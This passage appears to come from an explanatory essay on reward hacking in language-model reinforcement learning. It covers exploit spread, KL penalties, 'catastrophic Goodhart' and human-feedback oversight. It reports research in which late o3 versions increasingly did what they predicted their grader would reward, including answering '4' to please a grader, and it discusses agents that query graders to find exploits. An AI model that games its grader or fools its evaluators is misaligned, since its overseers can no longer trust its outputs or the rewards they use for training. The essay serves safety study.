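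The width of such a gap depends on the reward model. One reward model that Bukharin and colleagues attacked did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, so a policy could add it without losing reward. A pass-or-fail grader offers fewer intermediate steps, but a policy can still improve if a partial exploit fools the grader on some prompts and a better version fools it on more.

### Exploits that work on many prompts

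Because a policy uses the same weights for every prompt, an exploit that works on many prompts gets reinforced more often than one that works on a few. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a simple mathematical model to study one behavior of this kind, reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on its conclusions. Suppose a policy does this with probability p. Its average reward in one training environment is

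R = pS + (1 − p)L,

where S is its average reward when it reasons about the reward, and L is its average reward when it uses skills specific to that environment. The model describes p, S and L by their log-odds, which training changes. If training moves these along the gradient of R, the log-odds of p rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(S − L), and those of L at a rate proportional to (1 − p)L(1 − L).

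With p = 0.001, S = 0.8 and L = 0.2, the starting rate of improvement is 0.0006 for reward-seeking and 0.16 for the specific skill. Reward-seeking earns far more reward, but the specific skill starts improving 267 times as fast because the policy uses it in nearly every rollout. The specific skill may therefore catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. If reward-seeking transfers fully between environments and specific skills don't transfer at all, training on 267 environments makes the two starting rates equal. If the starting probability is a tenth as large, it takes ten times as many environments. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, a smaller starting probability also means that training must be more varied before reward-seeking wins, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

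The post cautions against taking the details of this model too seriously, because it treats every rollout as one of two types and assumes that transfer is additive. The same reasoning applies to honest skills such as arithmetic, which also transfers across many problems. Varied training thus favors general strategies over specific ones, whether or not they are exploits. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that training may favor widely applicable patterns of reasoning because it reinforces them in more situations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) provides a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

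A policy trained on hundreds of thousands of questions can learn an exploit only if the exploit works on many of them and the policy's search can find it. An adversarial noise pattern for one photograph meets neither condition, so training is less dangerous than the huge number of adversarial inputs to a reward model suggests.

### What a KL penalty adds

A KL penalty also discourages outputs that the reference model rarely produces, but the minimum penalty grows only logarithmically as they become rarer. If the reference model produces an exploit with probability p, a policy that always uses the exploit has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p). This minimum is 9.2 for an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000, and 69 for one with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The second exploit takes 10²⁶ times as many rollouts to find, but its minimum penalty is only 7.5 times as large.

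Suppose an exploit scores 0.5 higher than ordinary answers, which all score the same. If its reference probability is one in 10,000 and β is 0.05, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty uses the exploit 69% of the time. Doubling β to 0.1 reduces this to 1.5%. If β is 0.001, the coefficient that DeepSeek used, the best policy would use even the exploit with reference probability 10⁻³⁰ almost every time, but training would never find that policy. A KL penalty is therefore most useful against exploits that sampling can reach, since a policy avoids extremely rare ones mainly because its search doesn't find them.

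When an exploit earns reward in parts, the penalty is also spread across them. Each of the ten tokens in the earlier example adds a penalty of up to 6.9β, so training continues to add tokens only while each one adds more reward than penalty. If the trainer replaces the reference model with the current policy during training, as DeepSeek did, the policy is no longer penalized for the steps it has already taken.

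The penalty may fail to stop a policy from exploiting very large errors in the reward, because an exploit is worthwhile whenever its extra reward exceeds β ln(1/p). If errors follow a normal distribution, large ones are so rare that a strong enough penalty can control them. But if the chance of an error of at least r falls only as 1/r², an error of at least 1,000 has a probability of one in a million. Its penalty is 13.8β, or 138 when β is 10, so exploiting it is still worthwhile. A run of 5.3 million rollouts would contain about five such errors. Thomas Kwa and colleagues named this problem "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024. GRPO's upper limit on normalized rewards reduces the danger.

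### Policies that reason about their grader

So far, the policy has found exploits by accident. A language model can also think about who will grade its answer and what that grader is likely to accept, which greatly changes the probability of finding an exploit. Suppose a policy reasons about its grader in 5% of rollouts, and in 1% of those it thinks of a particular loophole and tries it. The exploit then has a probability of one in 2,000, however many tokens it takes to carry out, and would appear about 50 times in 100,000 rollouts.

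*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a simple example of such reasoning. The researchers asked a model from late in a training run for a random odd number, but the request included a block of text, apparently left in by mistake, that mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

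A model may act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so Højmark and colleagues developed a test that doesn't rely on its written reasoning:

1. They fine-tune one copy of the model on invented articles and papers in which graders reward a harmless coding style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. They fine-tune a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
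3. They give both copies the same coding tasks and measure how often each uses the first style.

The difference between the two rates is the grader gap. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A single copy might use the style more often just because the documents mentioned it, so comparing two copies matters.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to increase from the early versions to the late ones, while similar gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version's honesty depended much more on which behavior it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they tested a version of gpt-oss-120b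 that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model.

These experiments show that training can make a policy more likely to do what it predicts its grader will reward. They don't measure how well it discovers flaws it hasn't been told about. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A policy can learn to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about the grader, and one that reasons about the grader may still behave well.

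Reasoning also helps much more with some flaws than with others. A model can guess that a grader prefers long answers, or checks only whether the visible tests pass, because people have written about such weaknesses. Finding a string of gibberish that one particular reward model happens to score highly requires many queries or knowledge of the reward model's weights, because the string can't be guessed. Deliberate search is therefore most likely to find flaws that a person could understand, which also tend to work on many prompts.

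### Whether feedback can keep up

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that policies will exploit their reward models, although it grants that the adversary may in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method for adjusting a network's weights.) Ordinary training runs have found such exploits, which supports the essay's conclusion. But some of its evidence that all current systems are vulnerable comes from attacks with far more freedom than a policy has, so that evidence can't show how many of those vulnerabilities training would find.

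A commenter on the essay objected more specifically that ordinary training from human feedback can tolerate a vulnerable reward model if people keep providing new comparisons. The reward model only needs to be accurate enough about the answers that the current policy writes, and each round of feedback lets the policy improve a little further before the next correction. On this view, poor robustness means only that training needs more human feedback, and larger models have tended to need less of it. People must still be able to recognize the bad answers.

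The sampling limit supports this objection, since an exploit that the policy never produces needs no correction. But an exploit that it does produce may spread before anyone can correct it. In the earlier example, the exploit took about 110,000 rollouts to spread. If annotators check 1,000 random answers when the exploit appears in one answer in 10,000, they have about a 10% chance of seeing it. Once a sample of that size would contain three examples on average, the exploit is only about 3,600 rollouts away from appearing in one answer in ten. At 512 rollouts per step, that leaves seven or eight training steps to notice the problem, collect comparisons and retrain the reward model.

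Annotators can do better by checking the highest-scoring answers. If the exploit outscores everything else, the top ten of 100,000 answers would probably include it even if it appears in only one answer in 10,000. This doesn't work for a pass-or-fail grader, because an accepted exploit gets the same reward as any correct answer.

One of the essay's authors, replying to the commenter, agreed that online feedback helps but doubted that people could supply enough of it. The amount needed might grow only in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the reward model generalizes well from each correction, but exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one. The author expected the shortage to be worst when a policy has to exceed human performance, because it then can't rely only on abilities learned from human text and needs much longer training.

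The retraining experiment by Wolf and colleagues partly supports each side, because new comparisons reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Its models were too small to show whether larger models learn more from each correction.

The two also disagreed about how much harm an exploit does before anyone corrects it. The commenter expected mostly lower-quality answers, which companies have a commercial reason to fix. The author worried that rewarding bad behavior even temporarily could create a tendency toward it, and that later training might make this tendency better at fooling the reward model instead of removing it. Wolf and colleagues' results for the policy they did not restart between rounds show that damage from an exploit can persist, but not that the policy had become deceptive. The author had suggested rolling the policy back to an earlier checkpoint after each repair, which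 is similar to the restarts Wolf and colleagues used.

### Agents that search for a high verdict

Some alignment researchers see the problem in agents that consider many plans and carry out whichever one they expect a grader to rate highest, not in the use of a grader during training. Such an agent looks for adversarial inputs by design, because a plan that fools the grader serves it as well as one that deserves the rating. An agent whose goal is to make diamonds, by contrast, has no reason to look for plans that only make an evaluator believe there are diamonds.

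The argument rests on the optimizer's curse: when someone picks the highest-rated of several options, they tend to pick one whose rating is too high. If all the options are equally good and the errors in their ratings follow a normal distribution, the winner's rating is too high by about 1.8 standard deviations with 16 options and about 4.9 with a million. The effect is much larger when ratings are occasionally wildly wrong. It would be strongest for an agent that could consider every possible plan.

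Policy-gradient training reinforces the better outputs among those it has sampled rather than considering every possible plan, so it faces a milder version of the curse. To that extent, the distinction is sound, and it explains why a flawed grader in training need not lead to the worst outputs that the grader would accept. But it does not show that avoiding such designs prevents exploitation. The policy that learned to write an empty opening to a solution had no design for maximizing verdicts and didn't need to represent its grader, because reinforcing a common habit that earned reward was enough.

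The growing grader gap in o3 also suggests that training may produce agents of this kind without anyone designing them. Such a policy could do part of the search within a single rollout by considering several answers and choosing the one it predicts the grader will score highest. The policy's predictions about the grader would limit that search, unless its tools let it query the grader. It could then run a query attack before submitting its answer, and might find an exploit that it would almost never write by chance.
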